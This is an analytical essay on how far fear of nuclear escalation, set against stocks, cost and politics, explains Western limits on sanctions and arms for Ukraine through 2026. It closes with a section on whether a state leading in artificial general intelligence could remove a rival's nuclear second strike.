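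Fuel subsidies took another large share of Russia's oil income. The state pays refiners part of the difference between the export price and the lower domestic price so that Russian drivers don't pay world prices. These payments rise with the price of oil. Charter'97's *Russia Is Suffering Losses Despite Rising Global Prices For Petroleum Products* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts them at 405.9 billion roubles in November and 2.04 trillion for the year so far, close to the 2022 record, and attributes the extra cost to Ukraine's attacks on refineries. So Ukrainian drones, some guided by American intelligence, did much of the damage to Russia's oil income in 2026 that people might credit to sanctions.

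Russia's budget deficit after nine months was 37 percent above the original plan for the whole year, but still only 2.2 percent of GDP, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's nine-month budget deficit exceeds full-year plan by 37% at $61B*. Several NATO governments borrow far more relative to GDP, but they can borrow from lenders worldwide, while Russia has to rely on its own banks. Those banks were borrowing 6 to 7 trillion roubles from the central bank around the time of the government's bond auctions. Russia can finance the war this way for some time, but with higher inflation.

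Russian arms production grew throughout the first years of sanctions. In early 2024 NATO estimated that Russia was making about three million artillery shells a year, more than twice what the United States and Europe could make for Ukraine. By one widely reported estimate, output of the Kh-101 cruise missile rose from about 56 in 2021 to more than 400 in 2023. Some official figures make the industry look more productive than it is. Russia said it delivered roughly 1,500 tanks in 2023, but most were old Soviet tanks that it had repaired. The supply of old tanks will run out, but most of the shells and missiles are newly made.

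### How the chips and the oil got through

The chips for a missile fit in a small parcel, and many are ordinary parts also used in washing machines and cars. Traders in Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia bought them and sent them on to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower than before the export controls.

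China mattered most. Blinken said in 2024 that it supplied about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics and 70 percent of its machine tools. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese sellers charged Russia 87 percent more for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while prices to other customers rose only 9 percent. This suggests that the controls acted more like a heavy tax than a ban. Such a price increase might ruin a maker of cheap phones, but it matters much less to an army that needs parts for a few hundred missiles.

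China and India also replaced Europe as the main customers for Russian energy. In October 2026 China bought €10.7 billion of Russian fossil fuels and India €6.4 billion, the highest monthly total for each since at least January 2022. The EU was still the third-largest buyer. It had banned short-term contracts for Russian liquefied gas, but imports fell by only 1.2 percent in the following six months. Refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that process Russian crude sold €1.6 billion of fuel that month to countries with sanctions on Russia, some of it to EU ports despite a ban.

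Worry about fuel prices made these gaps hard to close. Even the first price cap was a way to avoid an oil shortage. When oil became expensive in 2026, the United States loosened its rules to allow deliveries of Russian oil loaded onto ships by 17 April. The Russian state outlet RT reported that this permission lapsed in June. In October, Trump announced that he had temporarily lifted sanctions on Russian fuel (The Moscow Times, *Germany Sticks to Russia Sanctions After Trump Diesel Announcement*, 2026). He and Putin had agreed that Russia would supply over 300,000 tonnes of diesel to America and other markets, but Wickenden found in mid-November that none had reached an American port. Washington also extended two licences that let some of Lukoil's business continue until April 2027 (Lester and O'Kane, *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027*, 2026).

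EU sanctions are hard to pass because all 27 members must agree. The 21st round took weeks of negotiation and came out weaker than the Commission wanted (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions*). Greece won an exemption for ships carrying Russian gas from the Arctic, Portugal and France objected to a ban on Russian cod and pollock, and Bulgaria kept the head of the Russian Orthodox Church off the sanctions list. The one urgent item was the oil price cap, which would otherwise have risen with the market price. The EU froze it for 12 months (Verhelst and Munster, 2026, *Greek gas concession unlocks EU’s Russia sanctions package*). The 22nd round, which would ban all tankers insured in Russia, also needs unanimity, and in late November the Commission had given no date for adopting it (h.ua, 2026, *Єврокомісія представила 22-й пакет санкцій проти Росії*).

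Each delay gave Russia time to buy tankers, find new suppliers and set up new ways to pay. If the West had imposed in March 2022 all the sanctions it had imposed by late 2025, the shock would have been much larger for both Russia and Western consumers, who paid record gas prices that summer even without the extra sanctions.

### Why the damage did not change Putin's policy

Sanctions have not come close to making the war unaffordable for Russia, which is one way they could have ended it, although *Russia Has No More Money to Throw at Its War in Ukraine*, by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the war's cost at over $200 billion a year and points to growing strain in the 2027 budget. Oil and gas now bring in only about a fifth of government income, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Oil and Gas Revenues Forecast to Rise 10% Year-on-Year in October* (2026), so even a large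 fall in oil and gas revenue leaves most of the budget intact. In the first ten months of 2026, revenue from other sources rose by 19 percent and spending by 13 percent.

Sanctions could also have persuaded Putin that Ukraine was not worth the economic damage. But he has accepted enormous casualties, and a leader willing to do that is unlikely to stop a war to avoid losing a few percentage points of economic growth. The balance of resolve matters here, as it does with nuclear threats. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, more or less conceded this in March 2026, when he said that Europe could neither threaten Putin by arming Ukraine nor choke him economically (Brussels Signal, 2026).

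Sanctions give Russia a reason to stop fighting only if stopping would end them. In December 2025 the EU decided to keep the Russian central bank's money frozen until Russia ended the war and paid reparations, according to KSE's *Ukraine Reparations Loan* (2025). Withdrawing every soldier would therefore not be enough to get the money back. There is a good moral case for this, but it treats the money as compensation for Ukraine rather than something to offer Russia in return for peace. An early American draft of a peace deal, described in ECFR's *Seven things to know about the EU’s €90bn loan to Ukraine*, would instead have put $100 billion of the money into rebuilding Ukraine through American firms and most of the rest into a joint American-Russian investment fund.

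Sanctions did make Russia pay more for worse components, sell its oil at a discount and lose access to roughly half its central bank reserves. Without these losses it could presumably have bought more weapons. But its demands on Ukraine have hardly changed.

### The dispute over the frozen assets

Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments. CER (2025) puts the sum at €193 billion and the interest it earned in 2025 at €3.9 billion. Since 2024 the EU has given Ukraine most of the profits. Taking the money itself would be a much larger step, because states have traditionally treated one another's central bank reserves as untouchable.

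When American aid largely stopped in 2025, Germany's Chancellor Merz and the European Commission proposed using Russia's frozen central bank assets to fund a "reparations loan" to Ukraine, eventually set at up to €210 billion. Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid for the war damage. Balliauw suggests that Merz was mainly afraid of asking German taxpayers for more money.

Belgium refused because De Wever thought a court might one day order the country to repay hundreds of billions of euros, enough to bankrupt it. He particularly feared a 1989 investment treaty between Belgium, Luxembourg and the Soviet Union, which would let Russia take its claim to arbitration. IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets for Ukraine* (2026) cites this treaty as one reason the plan failed. Belgium also warned that other governments would stop trusting the euro with their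 savings.

At the summit of 18 December the Commission suddenly accepted most of Belgium's demands. But Belgium also wanted the other members to give it an "uncapped" guarantee, and that word was still in dispute when the draft reached the leaders. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said her parliament would never approve such a guarantee, and Macron, whose country's banks hold about €18 billion of Russian assets, sided with her. Other leaders feared that Russia would retaliate against their countries' companies in Russia. ECFR suspects that this fear also influenced Meloni, since the Italian bank UniCredit has more than $10 billion of assets there.

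Within hours the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the EU's own credit instead, which left Russia's reserves intact. In August 2026, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland revived the idea of using the reserves, according to Gaveas (2026), in *FT*. One proposal would move the assets from Euroclear to a new EU body, so that Belgium would no longer carry the risk alone. h.ua's *Ідея перевести заморожені активи РФ з Euroclear у нову структуру ЄС* (2026) reports that in September the Commission had not yet drafted a law for it.

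### Whether nuclear fear limited sanctions

Putin gave sanctions as one reason for the nuclear alert of 27 February 2022. The American and European bans on dealing with Russia's central bank took effect the next day. If the alert was meant to discourage sanctions, it failed immediately. The EU has since adopted 19 more rounds.

No well-known statement by a Western official cites the risk of nuclear use as a reason for withholding a sanction. An official may have cited it in private, but the public reasons were all about other things. Balliauw's detailed account of the assets dispute, which draws on Belgian officials, describes lawsuits, guarantees and retaliation against companies, but does not mention nuclear risk.

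De Wever came closest to citing fear of a nuclear strike in an interview with the Belgian newspaper La Libre in December 2025. He said it was undesirable for a country with nuclear weapons to lose a war and become completely unstable, 112.ua reports, but his worry was that Russia would collapse, not that it would attack Belgium with nuclear weapons. He also said that Moscow had promised him and his country consequences "for eternity", and joked that this might mean sending the Belgians there. But the retaliation he then described was drones and the seizure of Belgian factories in Russia. In January he told an audience in Davos that confiscating the frozen Russian assets would be an act of war, according to TRT World, and again warned of the danger to trust in the euro.

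Russia did try to frighten the EU. The Star's *Russia's Medvedev says EU seizure of frozen assets could be tantamount to* (2025) reports that on 4 December, the day after the Commission published its plan, Medvedev said that taking the assets might be a *casus belli*, a justification for war. The plan failed two weeks later, but this does not show that the threat worked. De Wever had been publicly fighting the plan since 1 October, and the EU froze the assets indefinitely eight days after Medvedev spoke.

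If nuclear risk limits sanctions at all, it probably does so at sea, where enforcing them carries a more direct military risk. In May 2025 Estonia's navy tried to stop a shadow-fleet tanker, and Russia sent a fighter jet, which briefly entered Estonian airspace. Many of these ships used to fly false flags, which gives a navy legal grounds to board them, but Russia has been moving them to its own flag. Wickenden counted 62 Russian-flagged tankers in October 2026, carrying 47 percent of the shadow fleet's oil, compared with 20 tankers and 6 percent a year earlier. Boarding one of these would be an act against the Russian state, close to the clashes between the two sides' forces that George's rule forbids.

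Sanctions and weapons deliveries are not perfectly comparable, because countries that impose sanctions lose trade and cheap fuel, while sending an old missile costs very little. Governments also relied on sanctions partly because they had already ruled out fighting Russia, so nuclear fear may have made sanctions tougher. Still, the EU did not propose a ban on Russian-insured tankers until its 22nd round of sanctions, and the disputes along the way included one over cod. Western governments can delay for years without a nuclear threat, so a long delay over sending a missile is not, by itself, good evidence that they feared a nuclear attack.

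## How much of the restraint nuclear fear explains

Western governments had many reasons to hold back, and officials usually had more than one in mind when they refused a Ukrainian request. These reasons are easiest to tell apart when they would lead to different behaviour. A government afraid of provoking Russia would avoid the most provocative steps but be generous with everything else, while a government short of missiles would keep them regardless of how Russia might react.

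### What each explanation predicts

Nuclear fear has at least six rivals.

| Explanation | What donors should do | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fear | Refuse what might provoke Russia and give the rest freely | No NATO troops in combat | The shortage of interceptors |
| Limited stocks and production | Keep whatever is scarce, however harmless | Artillery shells | Refusing the jets that Poland offered |
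| Training and upkeep | Delay complicated weapons until crews are ready | The second year of the F-16 delay | Limits on where Ukraine could fire |
| Cost | Give cheap help and resist expensive help | The dispute over who would guarantee the frozen assets | Germany paying for long-range weapons but keeping Taurus |
| Domestic politics | Change course after elections and coalition deals | The fall in American aid in 2025 | No troops in combat, whoever governed |
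| Reserves for other theatres | Keep what a war in Asia or the Middle East would need | Tomahawk | Taurus |
| Fear of disorder in a defeated Russia | Ease off when Putin's rule looks shaky | De Wever's worry about an unstable nuclear power | Freezing the central bank's reserves |

Limited stocks explain less of the restraint than they seem to. By November 2022 NATO countries had given Ukraine only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of their heavy weapons, according to Euromaidan Press' *What countries have given the most heavy weapons to Ukraine?* (2022), so they had not run out of heavy weapons in general. But inventories include vehicles that don't run or that the donor needs for its own defence. Across NATO, the best predictor of military aid in 2022 was how much a country spent on operating and maintaining its forces, which suggests that the real constraint was working equipment. A country with thousands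 of tanks can also be short of a particular kind of missile.

Fear of disorder in Russia is hard to separate from nuclear fear, because people fear a chaotic Russia mostly for its warheads. Either fear would lead donors to help Ukraine survive but hesitate to help it win. Allison thinks the Biden administration arguably cared more about preventing a clear Ukrainian defeat than about Ukraine recovering all its land.

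The two explanations differ when Russia's government is in trouble for reasons other than defeat at the front, as it was in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries marched towards Moscow. Washington assured the Kremlin that it had nothing to do with the mutiny, as a government worried about disorder would. But Washington still approved a new type of shell for Ukraine two weeks later and the transfer of F-16s in August, so this worry does not seem to have delayed weapons.

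### Shells and late deliveries

Ukraine ran short of ordinary artillery shells, although Russia had not singled them out in its threats. In March 2023 the EU promised a million shells within a year, but it had delivered only about half by the deadline. Republicans in the US House of Representatives held up a $61 billion aid package from the autumn of 2023 until April 2024. Ukrainian gunners rationed their fire that winter, and Russia captured Avdiivka, a fortified town in the Donbas. Factory capacity was the main bottleneck, but funding also caused delays. The Czechs found about 800,000 shells for sale outside the EU, but raising the money to buy them took months.

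A shortage could even make a donor bolder. In July 2023 Biden approved sending Ukraine cluster munitions, shells that scatter bomblets and that most NATO members have banned, because the United States was running low on ordinary shells.

Fear also does little to explain why promised weapons arrived late. Partway through 2022, Germany and the United States had delivered less than half of the weapons they had promised. A government afraid of Moscow's reaction should hesitate before making the promise, because Moscow learns of it before the weapons arrive.

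Nuclear fear may still have indirectly limited the supply of shells, since a government that wants Ukraine to survive rather than win has less reason to order several years' worth of ammunition. But European governments had also bought too few shells for their own armies, so underinvestment is the simpler explanation.

### Britain and Germany under the same threats

Britain and Germany faced the same Russian arsenal, and Russia threatened Britain at least as directly. In May 2024 Russia said that Ukrainian strikes on its territory with British weapons would entitle it to hit British military targets in Ukraine and elsewhere. Yet Germany was more hesitant about giving Ukraine missiles. Scholz said in April 2022 that he would do everything to avoid an escalation leading to a third world war, and that "there can be no nuclear war".

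A shared threat cannot by itself explain why two countries behave differently. The first three countries to give Ukraine long-range missiles were Britain, France and the United States, NATO's three nuclear powers. That fits the idea that a state with its own deterrent has less to fear, but few other NATO members had such missiles to spare. Countries without nuclear weapons were bold in other ways. Denmark and the Netherlands were the leading donors of F-16s, and in February 2024 Denmark said it would give Ukraine all its artillery.

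The countries nearest Russia also gave the most relative to their GDP. In the St. Louis Fed's *Determinants of Foreign Aid to Ukraine*, the 31 European donors gave an average of 0.77 percent of GDP and the 10 non-European donors gave 0.18 percent. The Baltic states, the Nordic countries and Poland were among the largest donors. These countries would be in danger first if the war spread, so they should have given the least if fear of escalation were the main influence. But they also had the most to lose from a Russian victory, so in the earlier formula they put a higher value on helping Ukraine, which could outweigh even a greater fear of nuclear war.

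Germany has given more bilateral aid than Britain, so it is not a generally timid donor either. Its firmest refusal has been over the Taurus missile. Scholz's temperament cannot fully explain that refusal, because his successor, Merz, has not sent the missile either.

However, comparing donors can only explain why they differed. If Russia's arsenal restrained every NATO government equally, the comparison would not show it, and some limits were common to all of them. Even Britain did not let Ukraine fire Storm Shadow deep into Russia until Washington changed its own policy in November 2024, and no NATO government has openly sent troops to fight.

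Western wars against enemies without nuclear weapons help show how much nuclear fear restrained NATO in Ukraine. In 1991 the United States led a coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, although no treaty obliged it to. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo. Iraq and Serbia were far weaker than Russia, so a non-nuclear Russia might still have kept NATO out of the war. But NATO would have expected to win and would at least have seriously debated fighting, whereas in 2022 it ruled that out almost at once.

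### Biden and Trump

American military aid collapsed in 2025 although Russia's arsenal had hardly changed and Putin was making fewer nuclear threats, so nuclear fear cannot explain the fall.

Desyatnikov thinks Russian threats failed on Trump because Trump had little patience for theories of escalation, his unpredictability made him hard to frighten, and Russia's displays of new weapons had become absurd. But Desyatnikov also describes Trump delaying major weapons and sanctions for nine months while hoping for a deal, which complicates this explanation.

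Trump has also shown considerable fear of nuclear war. In February 2025 he accused Zelensky of "gambling with World War Three". When Medvedev brought up the Soviet Union's emergency nuclear strike system that summer, Trump said he had moved two nuclear submarines and that the word "nuclear" made his eyes light up. Allison concludes from this that Trump will remain highly sensitive to Russian nuclear rhetoric. Trump may be about as worried as Biden was but respond differently, by pressing Ukraine to settle and occasionally threatening Russia back.

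The change of president affected how much aid Ukraine got, who paid for it and which targets American intelligence would help Ukraine hit, but the United States still refused to send troops into combat.

### Limits that fell after Russia did nothing

Fear of Russia's response played some part in the limits, since American officials said they checked for a response to one step before deciding on the next. The best example is the approval of ATACMS, which came after a summer of strikes on Crimea with British missiles had drawn no Russian response.

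Western governments lifted other limits, such as those on strikes inside Russia, because Ukraine's need grew rather than because the strikes had started to look safer. These cases still suggest that fear explained some of the earlier restraint. Ukraine already had the HIMARS rockets it fired across the border, so a shortage can't explain why it hadn't been allowed to use them that way before.

The tests support a rough estimate of how much nuclear fear explains each kind of restraint. "Nuclear fear" here includes fear of any war with Russia that might turn nuclear, since the evidence can't separate that from fear of nuclear use itself.

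| What donors withheld | How much nuclear fear explains | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in combat, a no-fly zone | Most of it | Reluctance to fight for a non-member |
| Permission to strike inside Russia, until 2024 | Most of it | Scarce missiles that officials wanted to use in Crimea |
| Long-range missiles | Perhaps half | American stocks; German worries about taking part |
| Western tanks and fighters | Some | Bargaining between allies; training |
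| Shells and interceptors | Very little | Production; other armies' needs |
| Money | Very little | Budgets and elections |

These are judgements, not measurements. The middle rows are the least certain because officials had several reasons to refuse, any one of which could have been enough.

### Ukraine's attacks with its own weapons

Ukraine doesn't need donors' permission to use drones it has built itself, so its own operations give some idea of what Russia will tolerate, even where donors were unwilling to test this.

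Within two weeks of Ukraine's invasion of Kursk in August 2024, Zelensky told Ukrainian diplomats that the "naïve, illusory concept of so-called red lines" had crumbled, and that the West had no rational reason left to deny Ukraine long-range weapons. This was a sweeping conclusion to draw from a small operation. Ukraine never held more than about 1,300 square kilometres there, less than 0.01 percent of Russia, and Russian and North Korean troops had retaken nearly all of it by the following spring.

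The June 2025 attack on Russia's bombers challenged its nuclear forces more directly. Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks, parked the trucks near air bases across Russia and launched the drones remotely over the Russian mobile phone network. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* in Foreign Affairs, Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft, including some used for nuclear command and control, and destroyed at least ten bombers. Russia had said that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it retaliated by launching 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv and made no new nuclear threats.

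Ukraine could justify this attack more easily than its attack on the early-warning radars a year earlier because the bombers, as Allison notes, had been launching missiles at Ukrainian targets.

By late 2026, Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia had become routine. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that nearly half of the strikes recorded that month hit oil and gas sites, and that the attacks affected about 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity. Many plants reopen after repairs, so this figure does not measure how much capacity Russia lost. On 3 December, Ukraine said it had hit a refinery in Tatarstan, 1,000 kilometres from the front, that can process more than 16 million tonnes of oil a year (Rannou, *Ukraine strikes major Russian oil refinery in Tatarstan, General Staff says*, 2026).

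Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine is hitting Russian oil, petrochemicals, and strike bases* that ISW thinks Ukraine is attacking oil plants, chemical works and air bases partly because it has too few interceptors. On this view, Ukraine bombs the bases because it cannot shoot down enough of what takes off from them. If this is right, a donor who sends too few interceptors pushes Ukraine towards more provocative attacks.

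### Bluff, or a line nobody has reached

Russia's announced red lines have been poor predictors of its actions, since neither Ukraine's attacks nor the loss of Kherson brought a nuclear response. The Russia specialist Keir Giles already called the lines fictitious after the first year of the war, in *Russian nuclear intimidation* (2023).

Russia may still have a nuclear red line elsewhere. Attempts to locate it mostly focus on the outcome of the war rather than the supply of any particular weapon. An article in The Moscow Times (2023) considered nuclear war unlikely without an existential threat to the Russian state, to significant "Russian" territory or to the regime, and doubted that arms supplies would amount to one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and Escalation Risks in Europe* (2023) argued that Russia might still use nuclear weapons if its forces in Ukraine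 collapsed rapidly.

Ukraine's own attacks fell far short of these conditions. Russia lost ten bombers but kept its submarines and mobile missiles, which give it a secure second strike. Refinery fires cost the state money but do not threaten to overthrow it. As the earlier updating example showed, the lack of a response to one kind of step is weak evidence about the response to a much more dangerous kind.

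Donors also crossed the lines they considered safest and avoided the ones they considered most dangerous, so the long list of lines crossed without a response leaves out the cases that would be most informative. Nobody has seen how Russia would respond to NATO troops in combat or to the encirclement of a Russian army.

There may also be no fixed line to find. Allison quotes the analyst Nigel Gould-Davies, who argues that red lines are "nearly always soft, variable and contingent". Putin similarly warned in 2021 that Russia would decide in each case where its red line lay. If there was no fixed line, Washington could not have known in 2022 what Putin would do after a collapse, even with perfect intelligence, because he might not have known himself.

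There is reason to distrust confident claims that nuclear fear explains most of the West's restraint, or little of it. Chyba cites a study of almost 1,900 national security officials from 40 NATO allies and partners. When the officials said a statement was certainly true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Did the threats work?

Giles makes the strongest claim that nuclear fear explains Western restraint. He argues that Russia's nuclear threats were most clearly successful in deterring the West from giving Ukraine the weapons it needed to win. Leaders such as Scholz and Biden said openly that fear of escalation was limiting their help, which taught Moscow that threats work. Giles blames Western politicians and media for repeating the threats without comparing them to Russia's nuclear posture, which had not changed.

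He published this in March 2023. Donors later approved Storm Shadow, F-16s and ATACMS, which means that much of what he described as deterrence was only delay. He also argues that reports of Russian commanders discussing nuclear use in 2022 should be reassuring, because they considered the option and evidently rejected it. That inference is hasty, since they may have rejected it only because the army got out of Kherson intact.

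Anna Clara Arndt, Liviu Horovitz and Michal Onderco reached nearly the opposite verdict the same year in "Russia's failed nuclear coercion against Ukraine", an article for *The Washington Quarterly*. Horovitz and Arndt had already made a more qualified argument for SWP in October 2022, judging that Russia had deterred foreign intervention but had been "rather unsuccessful" in discouraging aid and sanctions. Its nuclear coercion of Kyiv had prompted Western warnings in return.

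Others agree that the threats mostly failed, but give different reasons. *Russia, nuclear threats, and nuclear signaling*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, notes that Ukraine kept fighting, arms kept arriving and Beijing disliked the threats. A policy brief from Queen's University in Canada argues that two Russian attempts at brinkmanship mostly failed because the allies' responses were firm but de-escalatory. If that is right, some of the caution that critics complain about helped to defeat the threats.

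The two sides agree about most of the events but judge the aid by different standards. Giles compares it with what Ukraine needed to win and finds that it fell far short, while the SWP researchers compare it with Russia's demand for no aid at all. NIPP (2026), an American think tank with hawkish views on nuclear policy, combines the two views, saying that the threats delayed and limited Western aid but didn't prevent all of it. The evidence on particular weapons fits this description well, although it doesn't show how much of the delay the threats caused.

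Allison considers a few of the limits real safeguards against a war between Russia and NATO, but thinks American policy was overcautious from early 2023. He prefers a rule, borrowed from the analyst Robin Niblett, under which Ukraine's supporters would have increased their help as Russian forces advanced, without directly threatening Russia itself. One weakness of this rule is that Ukraine gets extra help when it is losing ground but not when it has a chance to win.

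Allison's choice of early 2023 is also open to question. Russia had left several provocations unanswered by then, which supports him. But Ukraine's offensive that summer was meant to threaten Crimea, which was the scenario behind the 50 percent estimate. American policy was overcautious only if that estimate was much too high or the offensive had little chance of threatening Crimea.

Chyba judges the policy more favorably, counting as successes so far that Russia has not conquered Ukraine and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon. Ukrainian soldiers deserve most of the credit for the first, and a bolder policy might have achieved both and recovered more land. Still, his standard is better in one respect, because it includes the outcome that everyone most wanted to avoid. Critics who judge the policy only by territory overlook the value of avoiding nuclear war, which is impossible to measure.

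*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that deterrence by nuclear threat is weakening because opponents increasingly attack nuclear powers with conventional weapons. Its examples include Ukraine's attack on the Russian bombers, Iranian missiles fired at Israel, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. It recommends better defences around nuclear bases and fewer empty threats.

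The trend is less new than the essay suggests. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel probably had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In both cases, the attacker could expect that a limited war would not provoke a nuclear response. The essay accepts that deterrence still works between Russia and NATO, which have avoided fighting each other directly. The essay is therefore compatible with the hypothesis of bounded superiority, since Russia's arsenal has kept NATO, a much stronger alliance, out of the war but has not protected Russia from Ukraine.

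### Would faster deliveries have decided the war?

Allison claims that Washington's incremental approach in 2023 and 2024 let Russia turn the war into one of attrition, which favours the larger country. Other critics go further and say faster deliveries would have won Ukraine the war.

Critics of the delays in Western aid have a good argument about timing. Russia was weakest in the autumn of 2022, before its newly mobilised reservists had reached the front in large numbers. Over that winter it laid minefields and dug trenches across the south while Western governments were still debating tanks. New weapons also do the most damage before the enemy has adapted. HIMARS wrecked Russian ammunition depots in the summer of 2022, until the Russians moved the depots out of range. By the time Biden let Ukraine fire ATACMS at Russian airfields, Russia had moved most of its aircraft out of range too.

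Ukraine received a lot of help in the first year of the war. The Doha Institute's *Military Assistance and War Outcomes* uses Kiel Institute data to put bilateral military aid up to February 2023 at €68.5 billion. Donors sent few of the best-known weapons. The United States sent 31 Abrams tanks and Britain 14 Challengers, which would not have broken the Russian army whenever they arrived. Larger numbers might have, but donors held back mainly because of stocks, cost and politics.

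Ukraine also had problems that weapons could not fix. It divided its forces between Bakhmut and the south in 2023. It was also slow to call up younger men, and lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 only in April 2024. New brigades needed months of training whatever equipment they had.

The claim that faster aid would have been decisive is also in tension with the claim that it would have been safe. Suppose faster aid had raised the chance of a Russian military collapse by 20 percentage points. If a collapse brought a 50 percent chance of nuclear use, the aid would have added 10 percentage points of nuclear risk. If the true figure was 5 percent, it would have added only 1 point. Anyone who believes faster aid would have brought a quick and safe victory must therefore believe either that American intelligence greatly overestimated the danger or that Putin would have withdrawn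 his troops in good order, as he did at Kherson.

Faster deliveries would probably have left Ukraine with more land and fewer dead. They are much less likely to have ended the war, because Putin has kept fighting through losses that most observers in 2022 would have thought unbearable. The case for speed is strongest for air defence and shells, which carried little nuclear risk and which Ukraine needed every day.

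## What the case implies for a state that leads in AGI

An AGI leader might be even further ahead of its rivals than NATO is of Russia. Whether its superiority would still be bounded depends on four claims:

1. The rival keeps a secure second strike.
2. The leader presses the rival on something it considers vital.
3. The leader's means of pressure raise the risk of nuclear use.
4. The leader cares more about avoiding that risk than about what it would gain.

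If all four are true, the leader will hold back on that issue, however rich it is. It could still get its way on trade, technical standards or the loyalties of other countries.

By the earlier formula, the leader should act only if V > Δp × D. An AGI lead could let it escape this limit by changing any of the three quantities. If the leader could disarm its rival, D, the damage from nuclear use, would fall. The leader could keep Δp, the added probability of nuclear use, low by choosing less important disputes or kinds of pressure that frighten nobody. And if it were convinced that the contest over AGI will settle everything else, it might set V, the value of what it stands to gain, much higher.

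### Could AGI take away a rival's second strike?

The war in Ukraine offers almost no evidence about whether a state that leads in AGI could disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody tried to disarm Russia. Any answer has to rest on engineering and on guesses about what AGI could do.

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to let the leading state escape nuclear retaliation. The leader would need either a first strike that destroys everything the rival could retaliate with, or a defence that stops nearly all of the retaliation. A first strike means hitting submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target, whereas air traffic controllers run their very complicated system every day and learn from its failures. Fearon can't see how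 even AGI could reliably estimate its own chance of success.

The table shows how demanding this is. It gives the chance that an attacker destroys every target in a hypothetical arsenal, assuming the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | 10 submarines | Plus 100 missile trucks | Plus 290 silos and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 33% | 2% |
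| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Even with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each target, the attacker would face a one-in-three chance that at least one survived. Failures would probably cluster, because a decoy that fools the leader's AI once is likely to fool it repeatedly. Complete success is therefore more likely than the table implies, but if the attack did fail, more targets would survive.

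Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed the main parts of a nuclear arsenal with 80,000 Hours. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar to detect the faint traces of a submarine. But radar hardly penetrates seawater, there are tens of millions of square miles to search, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Missile trucks look easier to find, because AI is good at searching huge collections of images. But a rival can make them harder to find without advanced AI, by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks and moving the real ones under cloud cover.

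Missile defence faces similar problems. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a system that stopped every missile would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its bombers. A nuclear device would be harder to hide than a drone because it gives off radiation.

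### The case that a large lead would be enough

According to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could find nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure he is right. Nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple technology, and nobody can hack a warhead that isn't on a network, though an attacker might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

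*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, and one with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. The paper's possible routes to a strategic monopoly include sensors that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and an effective missile shield, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

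Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been out of reach because they cost too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the leader could afford to build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles.

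However, that example requires a hundredfold fall in cost, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the rival could still add much cheaper decoys. His own figures suggest that even a tenfold fall would be hard to reach. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale says his forecast doesn't depend on better robots, because production includes a lot of office work and overpriced parts, such as satellite sensors that sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

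His argument about surveillance is stronger. A large constellation of radar satellites built to look for submarine wakes could also track missile trucks, so the leader would pay once for both. But radar detects wakes only in certain conditions, and the laser satellites he proposes as a supplement need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down. The leader would still need underwater drones to follow each submarine.

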